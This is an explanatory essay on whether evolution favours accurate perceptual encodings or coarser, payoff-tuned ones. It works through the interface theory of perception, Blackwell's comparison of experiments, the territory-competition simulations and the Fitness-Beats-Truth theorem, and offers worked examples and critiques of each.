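# Does natural selection favour accurate encodings of the world or coarser ones that merge states?

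## Encodings, merged states and what accuracy can mean

An organism's senses have a limited number of internal states, so different external conditions often produce the same state. For example, two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to a human eye. These groupings affect how well an animal feeds, breeds and escapes predators, so natural selection acts on them. Cognitive scientists, philosophers and theoretical biologists disagree about the result. Some hold that selection favours senses that represent the world accurately. Proponents of the interface theory of perception hold that it favours senses tuned to reproductive payoff, whether or not the resulting perceptions resemble anything outside the organism.

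Vision scientists have usually held that natural selection favours accurate perception. Geisler and Diehl (2002), in *Bayesian natural selection and the evolution of perceptual systems*, held that perceptual estimates close to the truth are generally more useful than estimates far from it. Hoffman and Singh (2012) quote this remark and several like it. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, quote others, including the statement in Stephen Palmer's textbook *Vision Science* that "visual perception is useful only if it is reasonably accurate". The argument is that animals that see more accurately make better decisions and leave more offspring, so over many generations perception should come close to the truth. Researchers who accept this often model perception as Bayesian estimation, in which the brain combines an image with prior expectations about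 which scenes are common and arrives at an estimate, such as the most probable scene. On this account, selection has matched the brain's expectations to the real frequencies of scenes.

All of this assumes that truer perception is fitter perception, and, as Mark and colleagues point out, nobody can test that assumption without first defining true perception. An example from *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) shows the difficulty. A person who sees a bunny where there is really a tiger may be harmed by the inaccuracy. But the mistake is harmful because bunnies and tigers call for different behaviour. The example gives no reason to expect selection to preserve a distinction between two tigers that call for the same behaviour.

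### The parts of the models

Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* precisely defines the few parts that the models in this debate share. A *world state* is one possible state of the environment, and the model lists them all and gives each a probability. An *encoding* is the rule that assigns each world state to an internal state, or *percept*. The organism's *capacity* is the number of percepts available. An encoding *merges* two world states when it gives them the same percept. A *refinement* of an encoding keeps all its distinctions and adds at least one. The labels on percepts are arbitrary, so swapping "red" and "green" throughout and adjusting the responses to match leaves the organism's performance unchanged.

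A percept is useful only if something acts on it. The *readout* is the rule that turns a percept into an estimate or an action. The *payoff* is how much a world state, or an action taken in it, contributes to the organism's reproduction. A *task* is one demand on the organism, described by a payoff or value for each world state. Most organisms face many tasks, and their *task ecology* is the set of those tasks, weighted by frequency and importance.

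Berke and colleagues use the example of a frog to show that two encodings with the same number of percepts can both merge many states but differ in which ones they merge. The frog's eggs hatch only in pools that are neither too salty nor too fresh, and the frog has four percepts to cover the whole range of salinity. One encoding divides the range into four consecutive bands, from freshest to saltiest. Another groups pools by how well eggs do in them, so a pool that is somewhat too fresh produces the same percept as one that is somewhat too salty. This second kind is an *interface encoding*, which groups world states by payoff, regardless of how much they resemble each other in the world.

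To compare encodings fairly, a modeller needs a measure of how much damage the merging does once the organism makes the best of it. Suppose the organism must estimate some value $f(w)$, such as hatching success, from the percept alone, and pays the square of its error. The best readout then answers each percept with the average value of the states that share it. The average error that remains is the *Bayes risk*:

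$$R(p,f)=\sum_x \pi(C_x)\,\mathrm{Var}(f\mid C_x)$$

Here $p$ is the encoding, $C_x$ is the group of world states that produce percept $x$, $\pi(C_x)$ is the probability of that group, and the variance measures how much $f$ differs within it. The risk is zero exactly when every percept covers states of equal value. For egg-laying, the frog's interface encoding has a risk close to zero. The consecutive bands have a higher risk because the outer ones cover pools of quite different quality.

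### Three meanings of accuracy

"Veridical", the usual word for accurate perception in this literature, covers at least three properties, and an encoding can have one without the others. Two thermometers illustrate this in a world with only four states, 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees. The first reads "cold" at 0 and 10 degrees and "warm" at 20 and 30. The second is miswired, so its dial reads 3, 1, 4 and 2 at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees respectively.

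*Full veridicality* means that every world state has its own percept. The miswired dial has this property and the two-word thermometer lacks it. An organism needs at least as many percepts as there are world states to achieve it, so no animal can do so in a world of realistic detail.

*Structure preservation* means that relations among percepts mirror relations among world states. Mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism. For temperature, it requires that a hotter state never produce a lower reading. The two-word thermometer is coarse but meets this requirement, because it puts four of the six possible pairs of temperatures in the right order and ties the other two. The miswired dial ranks three of the six pairs backwards, as many as one would expect by chance.

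Dalla Riva calls an encoding *ecologically veridical* if it merges only states that no task in the ecology distinguishes. Two states whose values differ on tasks with positive weight form a *separated pair*, and an ecologically veridical encoding gives the two states in every such pair different percepts. The two-word thermometer is enough for a gardener who only needs to know whether to bring in the seedlings below 15 degrees. If the gardener must also drain the pipes at 0 degrees, the thermometer is no longer enough, because 0 and 10 are now a separated pair and it gives both the same word. The miswired dial merges no states, so it is ecologically veridical for any set of jobs.

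A scrambled dial is still accurate in one sense, because a gardener with a correction chart can recover the temperature from it exactly. A readout that can attach any response to any percept works like such a chart, and this is the sense in which labels are arbitrary. Order among percepts helps an organism only if its readout is restricted in some way, for instance to the rule "a higher reading means hotter".

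Much of the disagreement in the literature is easier to follow once these senses of accuracy are separated, because a result about one need not hold for another. Mark and colleagues compare a "naive realist" strategy, which mirrors the whole world, with "critical realist" strategies, most of which need only preserve relations. The frog encoding that Berke and colleagues call veridical divides salinity into consecutive bands, so it merges neighbouring states freely but keeps their order. Dalla Riva reserves "full veridicality" for encodings that merge no states, and sets no condition on order.

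### A world with four states

People often assume that more bits of information give a more accurate picture of the world. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests this idea in a world small enough to check by hand. The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to name the first bit. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The payoff is the average score over the four states.

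One encoding groups the states as {00,01} and {10,11}. Each percept narrows the four possibilities to two, which is one bit of information. The first bit is always 0 in one group and always 1 in the other, so the best readout of that bit is always right.

A different encoding uses three percepts: {00,10}, {01} and {11}. Half the time the percept identifies the state completely and gives two bits. The other half it leaves two possibilities and gives one bit, so the encoding keeps 1.5 bits on average. But 00 and 10 share a percept despite having different first bits, so any answer the readout gives to that percept will be wrong in one of the two states, and the best attainable score is 75%.

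The two-percept encoding also does better under squared error, with a Bayes risk of zero. In the three-percept encoding, 00 and 10 share a percept that occurs half the time. The best estimate for that percept is one half, which gives a squared error of 1/4, so the Bayes risk is 1/8. The three-percept encoding keeps more information about the world than the two-percept encoding, but only half as much about the answer (0.5 bits against 1).

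If the task is instead to name the second bit, the ranking reverses. The table also includes a third encoding, which splits one of the two groups {00,01} and {10,11}.

| Encoding | Information kept | Best score, first bit | Best score, second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| {00,01} {10,11} | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| {00,10} {01} {11} | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% |
| {00,01} {10} {11} | 1.5 bits | 100% | 75% |

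The two encodings that keep 1.5 bits get different scores from each other on each task. An encoding's score depends on whether it keeps the distinction the task needs, and the number of bits or percepts does not determine that.

### Why a refinement cannot lower the best payoff

Throwing information away cannot by itself improve performance. In the first-bit task, the encoding {00,01} and {10,11} does better than the three-percept encoding because it keeps a distinction that the three-percept encoding lacks, even though it drops others.

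Compare it instead with its own refinement, {00,01}, {10} and {11}. A readout that answers "1" to both of the new percepts behaves exactly as the old readout did, so the best readout for the finer encoding must score at least as well. The same copying works for any encoding $p$ and any refinement $q$. Since $q$ keeps all of $p$'s distinctions, the percept under $q$ fixes what the percept under $p$ would have been: there is a function $h$ with $p(w)=h(q(w))$ in every world state. Any readout $r$ for $p$ therefore has a copy for $q$, which first applies $h$ and then $r$, and which produces the same action in every state. If $V$ is the payoff,

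$$\max_s V(q,s)\;\ge\;\max_r V(p,r)$$

As a check, Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared every encoding in the four-state world with each of its refinements on three tasks. The finer encoding's best score was higher in 90 of the 135 comparisons and equal in the other 45.

The argument is a simple case of a result in statistics. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied experiments whose results depend, perhaps noisily, on an unknown state. He counted one experiment as more informative than another if, for every possible set of actions and losses, any expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. He showed that this holds whenever the second experiment's results can be produced by processing the first's, possibly with added randomness. Statisticians now call such processing *garbling*, and merging percepts is garbling without the randomness.

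The converse is harder to prove. It says that if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision problem, the other must be a garbled version of it. Blackwell proved this in 1951 only for worlds with two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the case of finitely many outcomes and gives a new proof without that limit. For perception, the converse implies that when neither of two encodings refines the other, each must do better on some task, because neither is a garbling of the other. The first-bit and second-bit tasks are examples for the two encodings above.

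Merging states before they reach the sensor can raise the payoff, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) show in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* with a world of three states. In state 0 the choice of action makes no difference, while states 1 and 2 call for different actions. The sensor always gives output A in state 0 and output B in state 2, but in state 1 it gives B two times in three, so it usually fails to distinguish the two states that matter. If states 0 and 1 are replaced with a random draw between them before they reach the sensor, state 1 produces output A two times in three. The best expected payoff then rises from 3/8 to 1/2, although the output carries less information about the world. This does not contradict Blackwell, because blurring the input produces a different sensor, which no processing of the old sensor's output could imitate. Merging an encoding's percepts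 only processes its output, so the copying argument still holds there.

An encoding can therefore do better than its own refinement only where one of the argument's conditions fails. The simplest case is when having an extra percept itself reduces fitness. Splitting {10,11} gains nothing on the first-bit task, so even a tiny penalty for the third percept puts the coarser encoding ahead. Mark and colleagues include such a penalty, reducing their truth-seeing agents' payoffs for the extra time and energy they use. The refinement may also be unavailable because capacity is limited, since an organism with only two percepts can add a distinction only by giving up another.

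The readout can also fail to use the information it receives. If an organism splits {10,11} but answers "0" to the new percept for 11, its score drops from 100% to 75%, and in that organism the coarser encoding is fitter. A readout inherited from another task can lower the score in a similar way. An organism that distinguishes all four states but still answers the first-bit question when the second bit matters is right half the time. Finally, when an encoding and its refinement score the same, selection favours neither, and a population may lose the extra distinction by chance.

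### From payoffs to populations

To predict evolution from payoffs, a model must specify how types spread. The usual rule is the *replicator dynamics*, under which types with above-average fitness gain share. A type with share $x_i$ of the population and fitness $f_i$ has share $x_i f_i/\bar f$ in the next generation, where $\bar f$ is the population's mean fitness. Suppose half of a population uses the encoding {00,01} and {10,11}, the other half uses {00,10}, {01} and {11}, only the first-bit task counts, and offspring are proportional to score. The fitnesses are 1 and 0.75 and the mean is 0.875, so the two-percept type moves from 50% to 0.5 × 1/0.875, or about 57%, in one generation. The ratio of its numbers to its rival's grows by a third each generation, and after ten generations it makes up about 95% of the population. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) notes that, on the biological reading,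 the rule assumes that generations do not overlap and that an individual's way of perceiving stays fixed for life. Fitness may also depend on the other types present. In the games of Mark and colleagues, two agents compete for the same territories, so an agent's payoff depends on its opponent's strategy, and each type's fitness therefore depends on the population shares. Those games assume an infinite, fully mixed population, where luck averages out. In a finite population, a fitter type can still die out while it is rare.

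## Interface theory and the simulations in which payoff-tuned perception wins

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A text file may appear as a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen, although nothing inside the computer is blue, rectangular or in that corner. The icon is useful because it lets the user move or delete the file without knowing anything about circuits. In *The interface theory of perception* (2015), Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue that natural selection has given all organisms, including humans, perceptions that guide action but in general do not resemble the world. In their theory, space, time and physical objects are also part of this interface.

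An obvious objection is that if a snake is only an icon, picking it up should be harmless. Hoffman and his co-authors reply that dragging the wrong desktop icon to the trash can destroy hours of work, so a person can take an icon seriously without taking it literally. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, since folder icons depict the real hierarchy of folders.

Their argument starts from the difference between the state of the world and its payoff to an organism. A pile of dung is valuable to a hungry fly and worthless to a hungry human, so payoff depends on the organism and its needs as well as on the dung. Lewandowsky (2015), in *#interfacetheory*, gives the example of an environment where red and green berries are nutritious while blue and yellow ones cause sickness. The theory predicts an animal that sees only two colours there, "gred" and "byellue".

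The theory's best-known example is an Australian jewel beetle. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that males tried to mate with beer bottles, and suggested that the colour of the glass and the reflections from its small bumps attracted them. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their observations that six males mounted bottles and stayed until the researchers removed them, and that one held on while ants bit its genitals. Hoffman and colleagues write that the bottles nearly caused the species' extinction, but observations of six males are far too little evidence for that claim.

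The beetle's encoding merges bottles with females, which did no harm until people began to throw bottles away. But both are brown, shiny and dimpled, so the example shows that selection can retain a coarse cue without showing that the cue fails to resemble anything in the world.

### From realist to interface

Hoffman and colleagues define five classes of perceptual strategy to make the theory testable. The examples in the table use the two thermometers from the previous section.

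| Strategy | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive realist | Percepts match all world states and all relations among them | An agent that registers the exact amount of every resource |
| Strong critical realist | The same, for only part of the world | An agent that registers the exact amount of food and nothing else |
| Weak critical realist | Relations among percepts mirror relations in the world | The thermometer that reads "cold" or "warm" |
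| Hybrid realist | A weak critical realist, some of whose percepts also match the world exactly | An animal that sees true shapes, but colours that exist only in its perception |
| Interface | Only that the probabilities of percepts depend systematically on the world | Any of the above, or the miswired dial |

The interface class includes all the others, so finding that an interface strategy had won would mean little. The theory's claim is about *strict* interface strategies, which do not preserve the world's structure even in the weak sense. The miswired dial is one of these although it merges no states, so a strategy's class does not show how much it merges.

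### Competing for territories

In the simulations of Mark and colleagues, pairs of agents compete for territories, usually three. Each territory holds one or more resources, such as food and water, in amounts from 1 to 100. In the earlier games the payoff is linear, so a territory is worth the total amount it holds. One agent chooses first and the other takes one of the remaining territories.

The *truth* strategy, a naive realist, registers the exact amount of every resource. The *simple* strategy registers only food, which it sees as green if the amount is above some boundary and red otherwise. It takes a green territory if one is available and otherwise picks at random. *Simple* counts as a weak critical realist because every green amount is greater than every red one.

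The truth strategy takes more time and energy than the simple strategy. In the basic game, an agent using simple always chooses first when the two meet, because perceiving more detail takes longer. Each agent also uses a fixed amount of energy per bit of information. With one resource and three territories, truth requires about 20 bits and simple requires 3.

If the largest possible amount is $m$ and the boundary is $b$, the average payoff to simple when it chooses first is

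$$\left(\frac{b}{m}\right)^3\frac{b+1}{2}+\left[1-\left(\frac{b}{m}\right)^3\right]\frac{m+b+1}{2}$$

The first term covers the case in which all three territories are red, and the second covers the rest. The best boundary is $m/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58 when $m$ is 100. With that boundary, Simple averages 69.7 before costs. A blind choice would average 50.5 and a perfect one 75.5, so one bit per territory gives about three quarters of the possible gain.

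At this boundary, simple drives truth to extinction even when gathering information uses no energy. When the two compete, simple chooses first and often takes the best territory, so the paper's formulas give it an average payoff of 69.7 and truth only 55.1. Two truth agents average 63.0 and two simple agents 59.1, so an agent does better by being simple whichever type it meets. In this case truth loses only because it chooses second. If a coin toss decided who chose first, truth would average 65.3 against simple's 57.2, and truth would take over.

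In the more complex games, the agent that chooses first is picked at random, and the payoff deducted for information matters more. With three territories and two unrelated resources, truth survives against the best simple agent as long as the deduction is less than about 6.8% of truth's expected payoff. Correlation between resources helps simple, because the amount of food then also indicates the amounts of the others. With seven territories and four resources, truth still wins with deductions of up to 11.6% of its payoff when the resources are unrelated, but only up to about 1% when they are perfectly correlated.

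Mark and colleagues conclude that a more complex world does not save the truth strategy. With more than eight territories, the largest deduction per bit of information that the strategy can withstand falls. However, the total deduction it can withstand rises from about 10% of its payoff with eight territories to 18.8% with thirty. Adding resources hurts the strategy more, and the limit is 3.7% of its payoff with ten resources and 3.0% with thirty.

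A further set of runs varies the number of percepts. When information carries no penalty, having more than about ten boundaries neither helps nor hurts an agent with evenly spaced categories. When each bit carries a penalty, the agent's payoff rises to a peak and then declines as boundaries are added. The Truth strategy distinguishes 100 amounts, so it incurs penalties for many distinctions that hardly ever change its choice.

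### A bell-shaped payoff worked by hand

Many payoffs peak at a middling amount of a resource. A little dew, for example, may be worth more to a thirsty mouse than a large lake. Hoffman and colleagues describe a simulation that Justin Mark built in 2013, in which robots gather cans from a grid. Squares with 0 to 10 cans are worth 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points respectively.

The same payoffs serve for a simpler task. Suppose that all eleven amounts are equally likely, and that an animal with two percepts looks at two squares and takes one. An encoding split by quantity could show 0 to 5 cans as red and 6 to 10 as green. Red squares are worth 4.83 on average and green ones 3.8, so the animal should prefer red. It ends up with a green square only when both are green, which happens 25 times in 121. Its average payoff is

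$$\tfrac{96}{121}\times 4.83+\tfrac{25}{121}\times 3.8\approx 4.62$$

An encoding split by payoff could instead show 3 to 7 cans as green and all other amounts as red. Green squares are now worth 8 on average and red ones 1.33. Both squares are red 36 times in 121, so the average payoff is

$$\tfrac{85}{121}\times 8+\tfrac{36}{121}\times 1.33\approx 6.02$$

Both encodings divide the eleven amounts into a group of six and a group of five, so they are equally informative about the number of cans. They differ only in which amounts they merge.

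| What the animal distinguishes | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.36 |
| 0–5 from 6–10 | 4.62 |
| 0–2 from 3–10 | 5.19 |
| 3–7 from all other amounts | 6.02 |
| Every amount | 6.40 |

The third row shows the best two-percept encoding that preserves the order of amounts. Moving the boundary recovers part of the loss, but 10 worthless cans still share a percept with 5 valuable ones. Only an encoding that does not preserve order can assign both ends of the scale to the same percept.

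The last row has the highest score, as it must when information carries no penalty. Distinguishing every amount takes 3.46 bits per square, against 1 bit for two percepts, and scores 0.38 points more than the payoff split. If the penalty is above about 0.08 points per bit, the payoff split scores higher. A penalty per bit doesn't change the ranking of the two-percept encodings, because it lowers all their scores equally.

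In Mark's simulation, the robots saw amounts in two colours, and selection acted both on how they moved and on which of 2,048 possible assignments of colours to amounts they used. After 500 generations, all the skilled foragers saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans in one colour and 2 to 8 in the other. Hoffman and colleagues take this as evidence that selection discards realist strategies. But the simulation limited every robot to two colours and did not test any that could count the cans, so it shows only which categories evolve under that limit.

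### Truth, critical realist and interface together

Mark and colleagues put all three kinds of strategy into one population, with a payoff that follows a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 20. Truth again distinguishes all 100 amounts. A critical realist strategy, CR3, divides the amounts into three consecutive bands and prefers the middle one. An interface strategy, IF3, also has three percepts: one for the best amounts, one for the fair amounts on either side and one for the poor amounts at both ends.

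An agent must now know both the amount in a territory and what that amount is worth. The model therefore adds a penalty for storing this knowledge, set at a tenth of the penalty per bit of perception. The total penalty is equivalent to 86 bits of perception for the truth agent and about 5 for each three-percept agent. More than three quarters of the truth agent's penalty comes from storing the values of 100 separate amounts.

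The table below gives the average payoff to each row's strategy against the strategy named at the top of the column, before any charge is deducted.

| | Against CR3 | Against IF3 | Against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR3 | 60.15 | 59.05 | 58.11 |
| IF3 | 63.19 | 61.77 | 60.83 |
| Truth | 65.72 | 64.46 | 63.43 |

Truth has the highest payoff in every column, so it drives out both IF3 and CR3 when information has no cost. It also does so in the replicator runs when its costs are 1% of its expected payoff. At 10%, IF3 takes over. The paper's two printed thresholds overlap slightly, but the payoffs in the table put the change between about 4.3% and 4.4%, a range in which truth and IF3 coexist. CR3 dies out whenever IF3 is present at the start. Without IF3, CR3 replaces truth once the cost exceeds roughly 9%.

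In larger worlds, IF3 wins even when truth's costs are lower. With thirty territories, IF3 drives out both rivals once truth's costs exceed 2.8% of its payoff, and with thirty resources the threshold is 0.5%.

The two realist strategies lose to IF3 for different reasons. CR3 and IF3 have the same number of percepts and the same deductions, so the gap of about three points between them comes entirely from where their categories lie. CR3's three consecutive bands separate low amounts from high ones, a distinction that has little to do with payoff here. Truth merges no amounts, so it can match each one to its payoff. It loses only when the deduction for its information exceeds what it gains from the extra accuracy. As that deduction goes to zero, truth's disadvantage disappears, but CR3's remains.

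This conflicts with a later summary of the research. Hoffman and colleagues write that veridical perceptions escape extinction only if payoff varies monotonically with truth, always rising or always falling as the quantity grows. But truth also wins when payoff follows a bell curve, which rises and then falls, if gathering information takes few resources. Their claim fits comparisons between strategies with equally few percepts, but it is wrong for a naive realist that needs few resources to gather information.

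The runs also leave out an obvious competitor, an agent that divides the scale into ten equal consecutive bands and learns which are worth most. It would keep the order of amounts, so it would count as a critical realist. With the same payoffs and free information, two such agents would average about 63.0, close to truth's 63.4. Its costs would be about 15% of truth's. Even when truth's costs are 10% of its payoff, this agent would do better than IF3 against opponents of either type, and would replace it. IF3's victory therefore depends on the choice of rivals, one realist with 3 percepts and another with 100.

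Mark and colleagues claim only that selection can drive truthful perception to extinction, and they say that their results may be an artefact of their particular simulations, whose environments, for example, do not change. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues found no runnable code that would reproduce the early simulations exactly, but readers can check the published formulas and payoff tables by hand.

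### False beliefs about payoffs

Selection can also favour error even when accuracy takes no extra resources. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated agents playing the Prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. An agent who defects against a cooperator gets $V$, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets $U$, which is less than 0.

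No agent knows the true $U$ and $V$. Each inherits beliefs about them from its parent, with occasional small mutations. It estimates from experience how likely its neighbours are to cooperate and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff under its beliefs, but the true payoffs determine its fitness. The simulation places 500 agents on a network where each has three neighbours. In every cycle, a tenth of the agents die and the offspring of neighbouring agents replace them.

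In a friendly world, with $U=-0.3$ and $V=1.3$, the benefit of cooperation is 13/3 times its cost. Most agents came to believe that cooperating pays more whatever the other player does, and none had the correct beliefs about the game. In a harsher world, with $U=-0.9$ and $V=1.9$, the benefit is only 19/9 times the cost, and most agents evolved roughly correct beliefs.

The false beliefs survive because offspring settle next to their parents. An agent in the friendly world who suddenly saw the true payoffs could exploit its neighbours and do better than them for a while, but defectors soon end up among other defectors, while cooperators mostly meet cooperators. Kaznatcheev and colleagues note that cooperation would not emerge in a fully mixed population, the kind Mark and colleagues assume.

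The agents in this simulation misrepresent payoffs rather than merge them, although Kaznatcheev and colleagues present the results as support for interface theory. Each run has only one true pair of payoffs, so there are no different payoff states to merge. The agents hold false payoff values even though they could represent the true ones. In perceptual terms, the readout assigns a false value to the situation, and a finer encoding would not correct it.

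The inherited numbers may also not be beliefs. Kaznatcheev and colleagues allow that they may represent emotional biases, such as a dislike of inequality. An agent who knew the true payoffs but also cared about its neighbours could behave in the same way. *Perceptual Rationality* applies the approach to public goods games, in which individuals act rationally on perceived costs and benefits that may differ from the real ones.

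## The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

The 2010 simulations depend on particular payoffs, costs and rivals. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues try to replace them with a general result. They claim that for almost any payoffs, a strategy that estimates the true state of the world loses to one that estimates only payoff, even when accuracy takes no extra energy. The five authors, including Hoffman, present the theorem as support for interface theory.

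### Two ways of acting on a percept

The encoding introduced earlier is called a "perceptual map" in this model, and the probability of each world state is called its prior. In the simplest version, a state always produces the same percept. The general version allows noise, so one state can produce different percepts on different occasions. The model fixes the organism, its condition and its activity, such as a hungry lion feeding, so that each world state $w$ has a single non-negative payoff $f(w)$.

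The organism chooses among several territories, perceiving each through one percept. It knows the encoding, the prior and the payoffs, so it can use Bayes' rule to compute the *posterior distribution* $P(w\mid x)$, the probability of each state $w$ given a percept $x$.

The *Truth* strategy finds the most probable state for each percept and treats the territory as if it were certainly in that state. It then picks the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff. The *Fitness-only* strategy works out the average payoff for each percept,

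$$F(x)=\sum_w P(w\mid x)\,f(w)$$

and picks the percept with the highest average.

For example, suppose that under percept $x$ three states have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and payoffs 2, 10 and 10, while percept $y$ guarantees a payoff of 5. Truth uses only the payoff of the most probable state under $x$, which is 2, so it chooses $y$ and misses a 60% chance of getting 10. Fitness-only uses the expected payoff of $x$, which is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.8, so it chooses $x$. Over many such choices, Truth averages 5 and Fitness-only averages 6.8.

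Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and a noisy encoding, in which an animal must choose between two percepts.

| | Payoff | Prior probability | Probability given percept 1 | Probability given percept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food 1 | 20 | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Food 2 | 4 | 3/7 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| Food 3 | 3 | 3/7 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

Truth takes percept 1 to be food 2, worth 4, and percept 2 to be food 3, worth 3, so it chooses percept 1. But percept 2 is more likely than percept 1 to come from the rare food worth 20. The average payoff is 5 for percept 1 and 6.6 for percept 2, so Truth always makes the worse choice.

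### The theorem and its proof

In the evolutionary game, two agents compete for territories as in the earlier simulations, with a coin toss to decide who chooses first. Each agent gets the territory it prefers unless both prefer the same one, in which case each has an even chance of getting it.

Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the highest and second-highest average payoffs available, and suppose that the two strategies have different first choices. Against a Fitness-only opponent, Truth gets its first choice, which is worth at most $F_2$, while another Fitness-only agent would get $(F_1+F_2)/2$. Against a Truth opponent, Fitness-only gets $F_1$, while another Truth agent would get the average of Truth's top two choices, which is less than $F_1$. Fitness-only therefore does better against either opponent, and under the replicator dynamics it drives Truth to extinction. By standard results, selection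 also favours Fitness-only in finite populations, although the population must be large enough when selection is weak.

What remains is how often the favourites differ. With $n$ percepts, the authors count $n$ ways for the two strategies to agree and $n(n-1)/2$ ways of pairing percepts. They divide one by the other to get a probability of agreement of $2/(n-1)$. The theorem then says that, over all possible payoff functions and priors,

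$$P(\text{Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth})\;\ge\;1-\frac{2}{n-1}=\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

The bound is 1/3 for 4 percepts, 7/9 for 10 and 97/99 for 100, and it approaches 1 as the number of percepts grows. This formula comes from the preprint. The abstract of the journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), does not give the formula, but it describes a measure of dominance that, like the bound, increases with the size of the perceptual space.

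The count behind the bound is wrong. The $n(n-1)/2$ pairs are pairs of different percepts, so they exclude the cases where the strategies agree. With two percepts, this count gives a "probability" of agreement of 2. If the two strategies' favourite percepts were independent and every percept were equally likely to be chosen, the strategies would agree with probability $1/n$, and the printed bound would be true but weaker than necessary.

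However, the two strategies' favourites are not independent, because both follow from the same payoffs and probabilities. If each percept comes from only one world state, the most probable state is the only possible one, and the two strategies always make the same choice. Fitness-only then never dominates, no matter how many percepts there are. The theorem as stated is therefore false for a finite world with a fully veridical encoding.

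The theorem's general setting has a continuous range of world states and a finite number of percepts, so every encoding must merge states. But the two strategies still agree if all the states that share a percept have the same payoff, which an ideal interface encoding achieves. Prakash and colleagues can treat this agreement as a negligible coincidence because they let payoffs vary arbitrarily while the encoding stays fixed. Interface theory, however, holds that selection fits the encoding to the payoffs, and the closer that fit, the less the two strategies differ.

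The proof also barely depends on how Truth chooses its action. The same count would give the same bound for an agent that acted on the *least* probable state. Fitness-only picks the highest average payoff by definition, so no other rule can do better with the same percepts. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular because evolution favours whatever traits improve fitness. This criticism is fair when applied to the inequality at the centre of the proof. The claim about how often Truth does strictly worse would go beyond that inequality, but it rests on the faulty count.

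Even a correct count would not show how much payoff Truth loses. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to $M$ and, for each percept, one state has a probability of at least $q$. Truth's first choice then yields, on average, at most $(1-q)M$ less than Fitness-only's. If the senses are good enough that $q = 0.95$, and $M = 10$, the gap is at most 0.5.

### One encoding, two decision rules

The theorem compares two strategies that read out the same encoding, so both merge exactly the same world states. Prakash and colleagues call them perceptual strategies because they describe each as the shared encoding followed by a step that renames the percepts from best to worst. Renaming percepts does not separate states that the encoding has merged. Both strategies rank percepts by payoff, so even Truth's new order does not correspond to an order in the world.

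Dalla Riva describes the theorem differently, as a comparison between encodings tuned to fitness and encodings that represent the world faithfully, and treats it as the special case of a single task. The preprint's proof contains no such comparison. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues more carefully call the theorem a general result "for specified strategy classes".

This matters because an agent can seek the truth without discarding its uncertainty. In the example with $x$ and $y$, an agent that keeps the whole posterior distribution knows that $x$ probably isn't the state worth 2. It also calculates 6.8, so it takes $x$. It knows more about the world than the Truth agent, which keeps only its best guess, and it does just as well as Fitness-only.

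Fitness-only needs the same knowledge to compute expected fitness. According to a draft of the theorem paper, quoted in a blog post on Hoffman's book *The Case Against Reality*, the strategy does this "via the posterior distribution". The result is also the estimate of payoff with the lowest Bayes risk.

The paper acknowledges that some Bayesian models of vision use the mean of the posterior rather than the most probable state. It uses the most probable state because that gives the best chance of naming the true scene. Using the mean instead would not solve Truth's problem. For the can-gathering robots in the previous section, 0 and 10 cans are worth nothing and 5 cans are worth 10 points. If a square is equally likely to hold 0 or 10 cans, the mean is 5, so an agent acting on that estimate would expect 10 points and get none. Any single estimate can mislead in this way when the payoff depends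 on the spread of possibilities.

### The critics and the authors' replies

The psychologist John Hummel raised a closely related objection before the theorem appeared. In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, he argued that the earlier simulations failed to separate perception from behaviour, because in them what an organism sees fixes what it does. He wrote that the "veridical" organism would do much better if selection or learning could also change the link between percept and action. He also called the veridical theories under attack straw men, since even most Bayesians claim only that a percept is likely to be correct.

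In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Singh, Prakash and Hoffman answer that their framework treats perception, decision and action separately. Their games "simply assumed that the decisions and actions were optimal, given the perceptual information available", so any difference in payoff came from perception. They add that perception and action evolved together in the robot simulation. Assuming optimal decisions is the right way to test perception, but in the theorem Truth's decision is not optimal given its percept. If it were, Truth would be the same strategy as Fitness-only.

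They reply to the charge of attacking straw men by saying that the simulations covered every possible definition of veridical perception. But their classification is only of encodings, so it does not defend the theorem's choice of decision rule.

The journal abstract says that *if* perception involves inference to states of the objective world, then a strategy that makes no attempt to estimate the true state does consistently better than one that estimates it. Prakash and colleagues say that they put both strategies into this framework only so that they could compete, and that the framework itself is mistaken. In their view, the brain does draw probabilistic inferences, but over its own representations, which need not resemble the world. Hoffman and Singh had already proposed interpreting Bayesian decision theory as a way of evaluating expected fitness instead of estimating truth.

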